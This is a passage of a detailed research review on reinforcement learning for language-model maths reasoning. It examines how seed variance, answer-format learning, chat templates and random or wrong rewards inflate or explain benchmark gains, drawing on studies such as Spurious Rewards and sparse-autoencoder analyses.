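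| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Starting model | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% |
| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5% | 26.0% | 88.3% |
| OpenThinker2 | Supervised fine-tuning | 53.0% | 41.0% | 81.6% |

Reinforcement learning added little to most models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. The Open-RS models, which had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, showed no statistically significant gain in the retest. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly and consistently. Its 8.3-point gain on AIME'24 is the difference between two ten-run averages, and is about three times the 2.6-point standard error from answer sampling.

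Hochlehnert and colleagues also count STILL-3 among the models without a significant gain. But its 6-point rise on AIME'24 is 2.6 times the corresponding error, so sampling luck alone is unlikely to explain it. The rise on AIME'25 is only 1.7 points. Their opening figure compares gains like these with the spread of the starting model's single runs. That is a fair standard for a result from one run, but it is too strict for ten-run averages.

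Training from Qwen base models produced larger gains, but some did not carry over to the next year's exam. LIMR gained 10 points on AIME'24 but lost 0.9 on AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the training improved results on the older exam more than maths ability in general. Leaked questions could produce the same pattern. Each exam has only 30 questions, so chance differences in which questions suit the model could also explain some of it.

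Supervised fine-tuning did better on both exams. OpenThinker more than doubled its starting model's score on AIME'24 and more than tripled it on AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning generalises better than reinforcement learning, but the comparison is uneven. The fine-tuned models could acquire skills by imitating solutions from larger, stronger models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had already been trained this way before reinforcement learning, so it had less left to gain.

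There are exceptions on both sides. OpenThinker2 scored below OpenThinker on MATH-500. Open Reasoner Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model on five of the six benchmarks.

### Training the same model twice

A claim that one training method beats another depends on how other training runs would have turned out, because a new seed changes the random choices made during training and so produces a different model. Someone choosing between two finished models does not need to know this. Few groups repeat whole runs, which can be very expensive. In the largest setting of *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), each run used 256 processors for about 44 hours.

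Zheng and colleagues trained models to write competition programs, using three seeds for each of three reward rules. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of pass@1 was at most 0.5 points, with averages such as 61.7% ± 0.5 and 61.6% ± 0.2. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.7 to 1.0 points. The kinds of failure varied more across seeds. Under one reward rule, the share of hard problems on which the larger model's programs crashed or gave wrong answers had a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

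*SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used five seeds for each of three methods of training a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The standard deviation across seeds was about 0.8 points for the average over seven benchmarks, 2.2 to 2.8 points on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions, and 0.7 to 0.9 points on PopQA, which has 14,267. On PopQA, independent luck on each answer could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.42 points, so the trained models must have really differed in accuracy.

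The seed had a much larger effect in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, in which Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to train a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. That range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that they had tested. One effect, of 6.9 points, was still credible because they could estimate it across 15 separately trained models.

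The weak run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% in the other two runs. Its logic score was 35.6%, against 56.2% and 54.0%. If the test's three subject areas count equally, logic accounts for about 6.5 points of its 7.6-point deficit. The logic questions have three possible answers (true, false and unknown), and Kirouane and Petrocheilos trace such swings to a shift in the model's default from "true" to "unknown". A small change in how a model answers can therefore look like a large loss of reasoning ability.

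Differences in training and sampling help to explain why the studies differ so much, although none of them tested the reasons directly. Zheng and colleagues started with models that had already learned to write solutions in the required format, trained them for thousands of small steps and sampled ten answers per problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos made a single pass over their data with a far higher learning rate, starting from randomly initialised add-on parameters, and took one answer per question. Format may matter most early in training. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), HumanEval scores after one pass over the data ranged from 7.3% to 73.2% across runs with different rewards, mostly because some runs had learned the response format sooner. After five passes, coding scores were mostly similar. With random rewards, whether the score rises or falls can depend on the seed.

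Other repeated runs fall between these extremes. In *Where and What to Reward?*, two runs of one recipe differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark except GPQA, where they differed by 4.0. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of how well AI agents can improve small language models, reports standard deviations mostly between 1 and 3 points across three seeds, but 5.6 for one maths result and 6.9 for one coding result. Measures of behaviour can be less stable than accuracy. In *Why2Speak* (2026), reinforcement learning runs varied by more than the difference between two reward rules, and under one of the rules the measured effect changed sign between seeds.

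The number of runs needed to compare two methods therefore varies widely. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that a 90% chance of detecting a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 runs per method, and a 3.2-point effect about 40. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the same formula gives six runs per method for a one-point difference. The 4.4-point estimate is rough because it comes from only three runs, and its 95% interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

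## Learning the answer format: what changed inside the models

The weakest of the three Greek runs lost points partly because the model left out the requested answer line. Conversely, training can raise a model's score by teaching it to put its answers where the verifier checks for them, even if it solves no more problems.

*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training models after pretraining, found that models often ignored the requested format on MATH even when the prompt contained four worked examples. Its test program therefore tries three ways of finding the answer instead of one, which sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points.

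*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of a gain from reinforcement learning can come from learning the answer format. It scored the same stored answers twice, using different extractors (the programs that find the final answer in the text). Asked for a runner's average speed, Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained on maths put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks only the second as correct. Over 500 multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, the measured gain was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 points with one that accepts a clearly stated answer, boxed or not.

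Format accounted for 82% of the average gain across four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, tested on multiple-choice questions outside maths. After removing the effect of format, the gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0. On a 32-billion-parameter pair, the share was about 2%, because the starting model already boxed its answers when asked. Format also explained almost none of the gain on MATH-500 and GSM8K when the extractor read only boxes, since models boxed nearly all their readable answers both before and after training. Lyu wrote the prompts for these tests, so the 82% does not apply directly to published scores. For one pair on the MMLU benchmark, a different prompt cut the share from 88% to 31%.

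### What the chat template does to a base model

Lyu's comparison leaves the model's text unchanged, whereas a chat template can change what the model writes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested models on MATH-500 with and without their official templates, at temperature 0:

| Model | Without template | With template | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 72.2% | 50.6% | −21.6 |
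| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 67.6% | 40.0% | −27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 82.2% | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 72.2% | −0.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6% | 38.8% | −4.8 |

The drops for the two base models were about as large when scores were averaged over 16 sampled answers. Scores for the Qwen instruct models, which had already been trained on conversations in a fixed template, hardly changed.

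Wu and colleagues repeated the training from *Spurious Rewards* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They concluded that most of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template, and that training only brought the model back to its score without the template. This fits the result of Shao and colleagues, whose model trained on random rewards finished at 70.8%. It fits less well with their model trained on correct answers, which reached 78.5%, about six points above the untrained model's 72.2%. The two groups' setups may differ in other ways, so the six points only roughly measure what training added. Wu and colleagues also suspect that leaked test questions account for much of the 72.2%.

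Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had made the same point four months earlier in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. In their tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on MATH-500 with no template, 50.6% with Qwen's template and 0.0% with the template DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. They guess that Qwen's pretraining data contained questions followed directly by answers, which would make a bare question the most familiar prompt.

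They also trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each template. Before training, its average score over five maths benchmarks was 7.9% with the R1 template, 24.2% with Qwen's and 33.1% with none. With suitable training questions, all three versions ended at around 40%, so the apparent gain was about 32, 16 or 7 points, depending on the template. Liu and colleagues describe this as the template destroying an ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds.

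The choice of training questions supports this account. With Qwen's template, the best final result came from training on GSM8K's grade-school problems, which nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. These easy problems are unlikely to have taught the model competition maths, so training on them probably strengthened methods it already had. With the R1 template, which suited the model much less well, training on a narrow set of questions levelled off at a lower score.

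### One set of features for the whole of training

These experiments use the model's answers to infer what changed. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) also examined the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns to rebuild these activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of "features". Because only a few features are active at once, many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a paragraph break.

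Separately trained autoencoders number their features in unrelated ways, which makes it hard to follow one feature through training. Du and colleagues therefore trained a single autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all its later checkpoints (copies saved during training), then froze it and used it to analyse every checkpoint. They trained their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO for 600 steps and saved a checkpoint every 50. The autoencoder had 12,288 features, of which 32 were active at a time.

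Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest changes came near the model's output. Du and colleagues identified each feature from the tokens on which it was most active. Those that strengthened responded to paragraph breaks, the start of a new step, the edges of formulas, and arithmetic operators, while those that weakened responded to connecting text and to the objects and units in a problem. Du and colleagues treat the first group as formatting, which is doubtful for the operators, since a model that writes more of them may also be doing more arithmetic.

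### Splitting the gain into format and correct answers

The reward required a correct answer inside a pair of tags or a box. Du and colleagues gave each model three scores. Strict accuracy uses the same rule as the reward, lenient accuracy accepts a correct answer wherever it appears, and the tag rate is the share of answers with the required wrapper, right or wrong. In one GSM8K example, the starting model got the correct answer, 7, but left out the tags, while the trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included them.

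| Model | Strict | Lenient | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After short training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Starting model, in the test of longer training | 5.0% | 30.0% | 10.8% |
| After 2,000 further steps | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the tag rate, so the gain can be roughly split between format and correctness. If lenient accuracy had stayed at 27.5% while the tag rate rose to 53.3%, strict accuracy would have reached 14.7%. Format thus accounts for 9.7 of the 12.5 points gained in short training, or 77%, and additional correct answers for 23%. For the longer training, the shares are 68% and 32%. These shares depend on which change is calculated first. If it were the additional correct answers, their share would be almost zero, because at the original tag rate most of them would still not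 have counted.

The evidence for the reasoning share is also statistically weak. The confidence intervals for the short run imply a test of about 120 problems, so its gain under lenient grading is four problems. If the longer run used the same test, its gain is 13 problems. That is about 1.8 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, just short of the usual 95% threshold, though a paired comparison might reach it.

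*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) reports a similar split. In two settings, 92.8% and 83.5% of the gain in strict scores came from a narrowing gap between strict and lenient scores. The lenient scores still rose, and chance is unlikely to explain the increase. But when people read a sample of the answers, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

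Du and colleagues also tried to reproduce the gain without training by adding worked examples to the prompt. On GSM8K, this raised the starting model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, the score rose only from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Although worked examples can teach more than format, they did not account for almost two-thirds of the MATH-500 gain.

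### The 29 problems

Some of the newly correct answers could still reflect new ability. To check, Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong at temperature 0 and got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled 64 answers to each from the starting model:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share solved by the starting model | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

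The starting model solved all 29 problems at least once, so on these problems training made existing successes more frequent. A single attempt by the starting model succeeded almost a quarter of the time, so most of the problems were not far beyond its ability. The sample is also small. Even if the starting model could not solve 9% of such problems, a sample of 29 could still include none of them. GSM8K is also an easy benchmark, and the result may not hold for problems that the starting model almost never solves.

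### Adding and removing features

A feature that grows stronger during training may not be what raises the score. Du and colleagues tested this by adding the strengthened features to the starting model's activations while it generated answers. At the best dose, strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2% and the tag rate from 9.2% to 60.0%, slightly above the results of short training. Adding random directions did not produce the same peak, and doubling the dose reduced strict accuracy to zero.

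According to the abstract, adding features recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but the published scores do not give that figure. The 14.2 points from adding features are 114% of the strict gain from short training and 40% of the gain from the longer training.

They also looked for features involved in reasoning. They kept those that were highly active in the starting model's rare correct answers, responded more strongly to difficult maths than to trivial questions, grew during training across several maths benchmarks, and played a leading role late in an answer. Removing this set from the trained model cut lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Other tests in the paper showed drops of 30 to 37 points on GSM8K. Removing a set of format features changed accuracy by less than one point, and removing the reasoning features had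 little effect on general-knowledge questions.

Adding the reasoning features to the starting model worked much less well. The best attempt gained 6 points, while reinforcement learning gained about 34. Du and colleagues found that these features stay active throughout the trained model's answers but fade during answers from the starting model. They suggest that arithmetic depends on keeping a process going, and that a fixed addition to the activations cannot reproduce this.

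The removal test shows that the trained model depends on these features, but it leaves open the central question of how the model came to use them so persistently. Training may have made an existing process more reliable or taught the model to sustain calculations that it previously could not, and the failed addition is compatible with both explanations.

The autoencoder could also have missed important changes because it left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The main measurements of change came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its solution. The models are small, too. Similar format features grew stronger in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the removal tests gave clear results only at 1.5 billion.

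*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), another study of model internals, offers some support. It concludes that reinforcement learning changes the final output probabilities but leaves the internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

### Format early, capability later

If format is easier to learn than the task itself, the two should improve at different times. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, derive this prediction from a measure of how much useful information a model absorbs from its training data. For n training examples, it is

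excess description length = (sum of the losses on each example before the model trains on it) − n × (final test loss)

The loss is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's probabilities, so it is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. Suppose the losses on four examples are 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, for a total of 12, and the final model averages 1.5 bits on new examples, or 6 bits for four. The excess description length is 12 − 6 = 6 bits. If the labels are random, nothing the model learns helps on new examples, and the expected excess description length is zero.

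A required format, such as beginning with "The answer is", has little variety, so a model can learn it from a few examples. Learning to find the right answer usually takes more. Donoway and colleagues therefore expect the information gained per example to fall once the model knows the format, and then to rise or level off as it learns the task. They recommend counting only the answer tokens when measuring capability, because format can otherwise hide the later pattern. This is a simplified model of supervised fine-tuning, not a result about reinforcement learning.

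The possible gains in reward give a separate reason to expect the same order in Du and colleagues' training. Their starting model wrapped 9.2% of its answers and got 27.5% right under lenient scoring. Perfect wrapping would multiply its reward by about 11, while perfect reasoning would multiply it by less than 4. Early in training, the model can therefore gain more by learning the format, which is also easier to learn.

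Their results fit this. About 86% of the total increase in feature strength happened in the first 50 steps, mostly in format features. Lyu also cites a report by Xiaomi's model team that the first reinforcement learning steps mainly taught its MiMo model to suit the answer extractor. But Du and colleagues saved a checkpoint only every 50 steps, so most of the change falls between the first two checkpoints, and the order of events within that interval is unknown. Feature strength is also only an indirect measure of accuracy.

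Researchers could test the prediction by saving checkpoints every few steps early in training, testing each one on the same several hundred questions, and plotting the tag rate alongside lenient accuracy. The learning rate should stay constant, because in Du and colleagues' first run a falling learning rate produced a plateau that looked like a limit on ability. The prediction would hold if the tag rate rose quickly and levelled off while lenient accuracy kept climbing, and would fail if the two rose together. A second run could start from a model that had already learned the format from a few examples. The early jump in strict accuracy should then disappear, while any later rise should remain.

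## Random and wrong rewards that raised Qwen's maths scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, which first came out in May 2025 and later appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Shao and colleagues tested five rewards. They started with an ordinary answer key and weakened the link between reward and correctness until the reward was random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with all five, including a reward for putting any answer in a box, which provides information about format but not mathematics.

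### Five rewards, one recipe

Each run used GRPO on the questions behind DeepScaleR. At every step the model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 64 questions, and the trainer made eight updates from these 1,024 rollouts. A run took about a day on eight A100 processors. Only the rule for earning a reward of 1 changed:

- **Correct answers:** the final answer matches the answer key.
- **Majority vote:** the final answer matches the one the starting model gave most often in 64 attempts before training, whether or not it is right.
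- **Wrong labels:** the final answer matches a majority answer that the key marks as wrong. Training used only questions with such an answer.
- **Random:** each rollout has a 50% chance of a reward, whatever it contains.
- **Format:** the rollout contains a box with something in it.

The table gives the MATH-500 scores. The starting model scored 49.4%, the figure that the 2025 audit disputed.

| Reward | Step 150 | Step 300 | Gain after 300 steps |
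|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.2% | 78.5% | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 76.5% | 27.1 points |
| Wrong labels | 73.6% | 73.5% | 24.1 points |
| Random | 65.0% | 70.8% | 21.4 points |
| Format | 71.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 points |

These gains are far too large to be sampling luck on 500 questions, but whether format or random rewards produce the larger gain depends on when training stops. At step 150, format leads random by more than 6 points. By step 300, it trails by almost 8, because the format run's score fell while the random run's was still rising. The first release ranked format above random. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an article by co-author Nathan Lambert, lists gains of 19.8 points for format rewards, 15.8 for random rewards and 24.6 for correct answers.

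Changing the probability of a random reward from 50% to 70%, 30% or even 0.1% still eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing any reward, so on average only about one of the 64 questions in each step changed the model. At a probability of zero, the score did not change, as expected when every advantage is zero. Runs with other random seeds also improved consistently, so the gains were not due to one lucky run.

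Researchers disagree about why random rewards raised Qwen's maths scores. Shao and colleagues left the question open in June 2025, but in their 2026 revision they attribute the gains to GRPO's clipping rule. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes a competing explanation, and Wu and colleagues suspect that leaked test questions are the cause.

### Wrong labels that were right

Shao and colleagues suggested two reasons why wrong labels might help. First, many wrong answers are close to the right one, so the reward still favours reasoning that is mostly sound. Second, a rollout can only match a label if it reaches a readable final answer, so the reward also works as a format reward.

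Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of the "wrong" labels were correct, which is a simpler explanation. Some questions had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. For others, the checking program failed to recognise an equivalent expression. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each question, compared the labels with these lists, and refined the procedure by hand until a sample of 100 showed no mistakes. They removed 16.4% of the data, or about 2,500 questions, and kept 12,769.

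A few thousand accidentally correct labels could matter a great deal. In Shao and colleagues' own tests, training on a single question with a correct answer raised the score by 26.0 points.

After the cleaning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on wrong labels than when trained on correct ones, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on the AMC and AIME exams. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of 5.0 points on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang used a learning rate ten times higher, which may explain some of the difference. They also found that wrong labels did no better than the format reward. In the original results, wrong labels led the format reward by only about 2 points at step 150.

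Zhu and Kang conclude that the earlier evidence for learning from wrong labels is invalid. That evidence was certainly weaker than it looked, but training on their cleaned wrong labels still raised the single-attempt score above the starting model's. Their criticism also doesn't apply to the coin-toss result, because random rewards use no labels. They tried random labels too, giving each question an arbitrary whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its answer, and the model ended 7 to 28 points below where it started. This differs from a coin toss, which rewards any rollout with the same probability, because a random label rewards only the rare rollout that ends in that number.

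The effect of wrong labels depends on the model and the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science when up to 70% of the labels were wrong, while Llama's gains shrank once half were wrong. Llama's rewards during maths training rose at almost the same rate with right and wrong labels, a sign that it was memorising the answers it was given. Qwen did no better than Llama on graph problems.

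### Other models and a newer exam

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. Both general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with all four non-random rewards. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved with the correct-answer and majority-vote rewards, and OLMo2-7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved only with the correct-answer reward. The other rewards barely changed these two models' scores or lowered them. Size also seems to matter. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took more than 100 steps to benefit from random rewards and then gained only 4.9 points on the AMC questions.

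Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods on all ten models: training on a single question, and Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), which rewards agreement with the model's own majority answers to the test questions. Both worked on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, failed on the others. Some of the failures may come from unsuitable settings, because they did little tuning for each model. Their single-question training took Qwen2.5-7B to 54.8% on MATH-500, but the model released by the method's inventors scored 71.2% in the same test.

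Later work found gains outside the Qwen family. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, gave random rewards to saved copies of OLMo-2-7B and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. A copy from the end of pretraining gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs. Mid-training is a later stage that uses a smaller set of high-quality and task-focused text. A copy from early in that stage started at 13.5% and gained 13.7 points on average, and its best run reached 57.0%. Results differed widely between runs, and each copy learned from a fixed set of its own answers rather than new ones written during training. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only Qwen responds to random rewards. The stage of training a model has reached also seems to matter.

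Wu et al. (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, report that many of the surprising results appear only when the model already suits the task well, while ordinary reinforcement learning with correct rewards also works on harder tasks.

On the 2024 AIME exam, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with correct rewards, 10.3 with format rewards, and 10.2 with either wrong labels or random rewards. On the 2025 exam, which appeared after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear lead, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues warn that differences below about 2 points may not be meaningful on a 30-question exam, so the smallest of these changes can't be distinguished from no gain. They suspect that the newer questions are less similar to Qwen's pretraining data. That would suggest that spurious rewards bring out what the model already knows,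 which helps less on unfamiliar problems.

Shao and colleagues recommend including spurious rewards in future experiments as a control. By that standard, a new training signal that raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 70% on MATH-500 has done no better than random rewards. The control is informative only if the model still has room to improve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, hardly improved with any reward, even one for correct answers.

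### Code reasoning

Shao and colleagues looked for a behaviour that could explain why the models responded so differently. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers and predicted the output, since it could not run the code. They call this code reasoning, and count any answer that contains the word "python" as an instance of it.

When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program, predicted its output as 10.816653826391969, which is accurate to 14 decimal places, and converted this to the exact answer, 3√13. Its predictions are sometimes wrong. For a program that converted 999 to base six, it predicted 4323 instead of 4343.

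Whether the model uses code depends on the wording of the question. It kept using code when Shao and colleagues changed 999 to other numbers. When they reworded the question to be about counting objects with only the digits 0 to 5, the model recognised the same problem but worked it out in words. They infer that its pretraining included many maths questions of the usual form with solutions in code.

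The June 2025 text gives two figures for the accuracy of answers without code, 28.0% in the introduction and 35.0% in a table. Only 28.0% is consistent with the total score of 49.4%. If 65% of answers use code and 60.9% of those are right, 28.0% accuracy on the rest gives a total of 49.4%, while 35.0% gives 51.8%. The table's figures for the three other models that wrote code match their total scores, so 35.0% is probably an error. The table below uses 28.0%.

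| Starting model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

Answers with code were better than answers without it for the two maths models, and worse for the other two. The figure for OLMo2-7B-SFT (a version of OLMo2-7B with supervised fine-tuning) is weak evidence, because the model wrote only ten answers without code. The Llama instruct models, OLMo2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote code.

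The share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that used code rose along with accuracy. It reached about 90% within 15 steps with every reward except the random one, which raised it more slowly, to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues therefore propose that training amplifies what the model already tends to do, which helps only when that tendency leads to right answers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote no code and still improved with the non-random rewards.

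### Where the extra correct answers came from

To estimate how much of the gain came from switching to code, Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test questions into four groups, according to whether the model used code or plain language before and after training. The contribution of a group is

contribution = (extra correct answers in the group) / (extra correct answers on the whole test)

where losses count as negative. The published percentages for the format run at step 150 correspond to these counts:

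| Style before and after | Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, then code | 314 | 191 | 212 | +21 | 19% |
| Code, then plain language | 11 | 7 | 5 | −2 | −2% |
| Plain language, then code | 152 | 36 | 119 | +83 | 75% |
| Plain language, then plain language | 23 | 13 | 21 | +8 | 7% |
| Whole test | 500 | 247 | 357 | +110 | |

Of the 110 extra correct answers, 83 came from the 152 questions on which the model switched from plain language to code. Averaged over all five rewards, such questions contributed 58.3% of the gain. The same calculation for each reward shows how much this average hides:

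| Reward | Extra correct answers | From switches to code | Contribution | Answers with code at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 144 | 36 | 25% | 47% |
| Majority vote | 135 | 68 | 50% | 72% |
| Wrong labels | 121 | 71 | 59% | 86% |
| Format | 110 | 83 | 75% | 93% |
| Random | 78 | 64 | 82% | 82% |

The less a reward depended on the right answer, the larger the share of its gain that came from the model switching to code. Random rewards seem to have done little to improve how well the model used code. On the 268 questions where it used code both before and after training, the number of correct answers fell from 164 to 155.

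The contribution score can overstate the effect of switching to code because it credits the switch with everything that changed on those questions. An alternative is to keep the starting accuracies fixed and change only the mix of styles. In the format run, 93.2% of answers at 60.9% accuracy and 6.8% at 28.0% would give a score of 58.7%. That is 9.3 points above the start, or 42% of the 22-point gain, compared with 75% by the contribution score. The questions that switched ended up 78% correct, well above the starting model's usual accuracy with code. They may have been unusually well suited to code, or something else may have improved at the same time.

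One possible explanation for the gains is that the models learned to repeat themselves less. The Qwen2.5-Math models are more prone than Llama or OLMo to repeating the same text, and this often doesn't happen in answers that contain code. When Shao and colleagues rewarded every answer in which no string appeared more than ten times, both Qwen2.5-Math models improved, while other models gained little or got worse.

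Answer format is another possible explanation. With the standard prompt, the test program could read only 78.9% of the starting model's answers. If the unreadable answers had been right as often as the rest, making them readable would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 63%, close to where the format run finished. That assumption is generous, because a model that doesn't put its answer in a box has often gone wrong in other ways. Even then, readability cannot explain the 71.4% that the format run reached at step 150. It also cannot explain why the meaningless filler prompt gave a higher score than the standardised tests' prompt, since fewer of its answers were readable (84.1% against 93.1%).

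### Forcing, rewarding and forbidding code

Changing how often the model uses code is a more direct test. The forced Python opening, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 64.4% without training, lowered the two OLMo models' scores by 1 to 3 points. It raised the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which never used code unprompted, from 3.0% to 13.0%, but with such a low starting score, almost any change to the model's opening words might have helped.

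Shao and colleagues then trained models with a reward that depended only on whether the answer contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers. The Qwen2.5-Math models gained as much as they had from the forced opening, or more, while other models improved little.

The last intervention gave a reward only if the answer met the original condition and did not contain "python". Under this rule, the format reward stopped improving Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is good evidence that its earlier gain had depended on code. With wrong labels, the rule reduced the gains on the AMC and AIME exams but not on MATH-500, even though switches to code had contributed 59% of the original gain there. The model evidently had another way to get many of those questions right. A contribution score describes the route a model took in one run, and the model might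 have done as well without that route.

The ban on rewarding answers that contain code often helped models that use code badly. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse with the format reward or wrong labels alone, but with the ban it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively. These rewards therefore failed on OLMo partly because they made it use code more often. The published results of the ban do not include random rewards, so the evidence that code explains the gains from those rewards rests on the prompt, the "python" reward and the counts of switched answers.

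### Why code use falls again under correct rewards

With correct rewards, code use also rose sharply at first, but then declined as plain-language answers improved. By step 150 it was down to 47%, below the starting level. The share of plain-language answers that were correct had risen from 28% before training to 82% (216 of 263), compared with 74% for answers with code. These percentages cover different sets of questions, but the improvement is just as clear on the 103 questions that the model answered in plain language both before training and at step 150, where correct answers rose from 29 to 91.

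Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns real knowledge from correct rewards. The results of the code ban and the 2025 AIME also suggest that correct rewards do more than amplify one habit. It is less certain that they taught the model anything new. Under random rewards, the model went from 15 correct to 31 on the 33 questions it kept answering in plain language, so plain-language accuracy can rise steeply without any information about the answers. That group is small, and its questions may have been easy to solve in words. But Karan and Du's power sampling also got 74.8% on MATH-500 from the same starting model with no training. A more direct check would be to sample many plain-language answers to the 103 questions from the starting model and count how many of the questions it can already solve.

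## Why random rewards can raise a score

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with rewards assigned at random, which contain no information about mathematics. Shao and colleagues point out that the gain cannot be explained by the model usually being right on the training questions, even though most rewards would then go to right answers. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so if most of the rewarded rollouts are right, most of the penalised ones are right too.

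Suppose coin tosses give four rollouts rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, so their advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The opposite tosses are equally likely and reverse the sign of every advantage, so the two updates cancel on average. The same is true of every other set of tosses, whatever the rollouts contain. In a 2025 research note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues conclude that the score should stay flat when averaged over many runs.

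An explanation of the gain must show what changes the model when the reward contains no information, and why that change raises the score. Wu and colleagues and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trace the gains to memorised test answers. Memorisation could explain why the change raises the score, but a random reward does not favour memorised answers over others, so something else must cause the change to begin.

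### What a zero average leaves open

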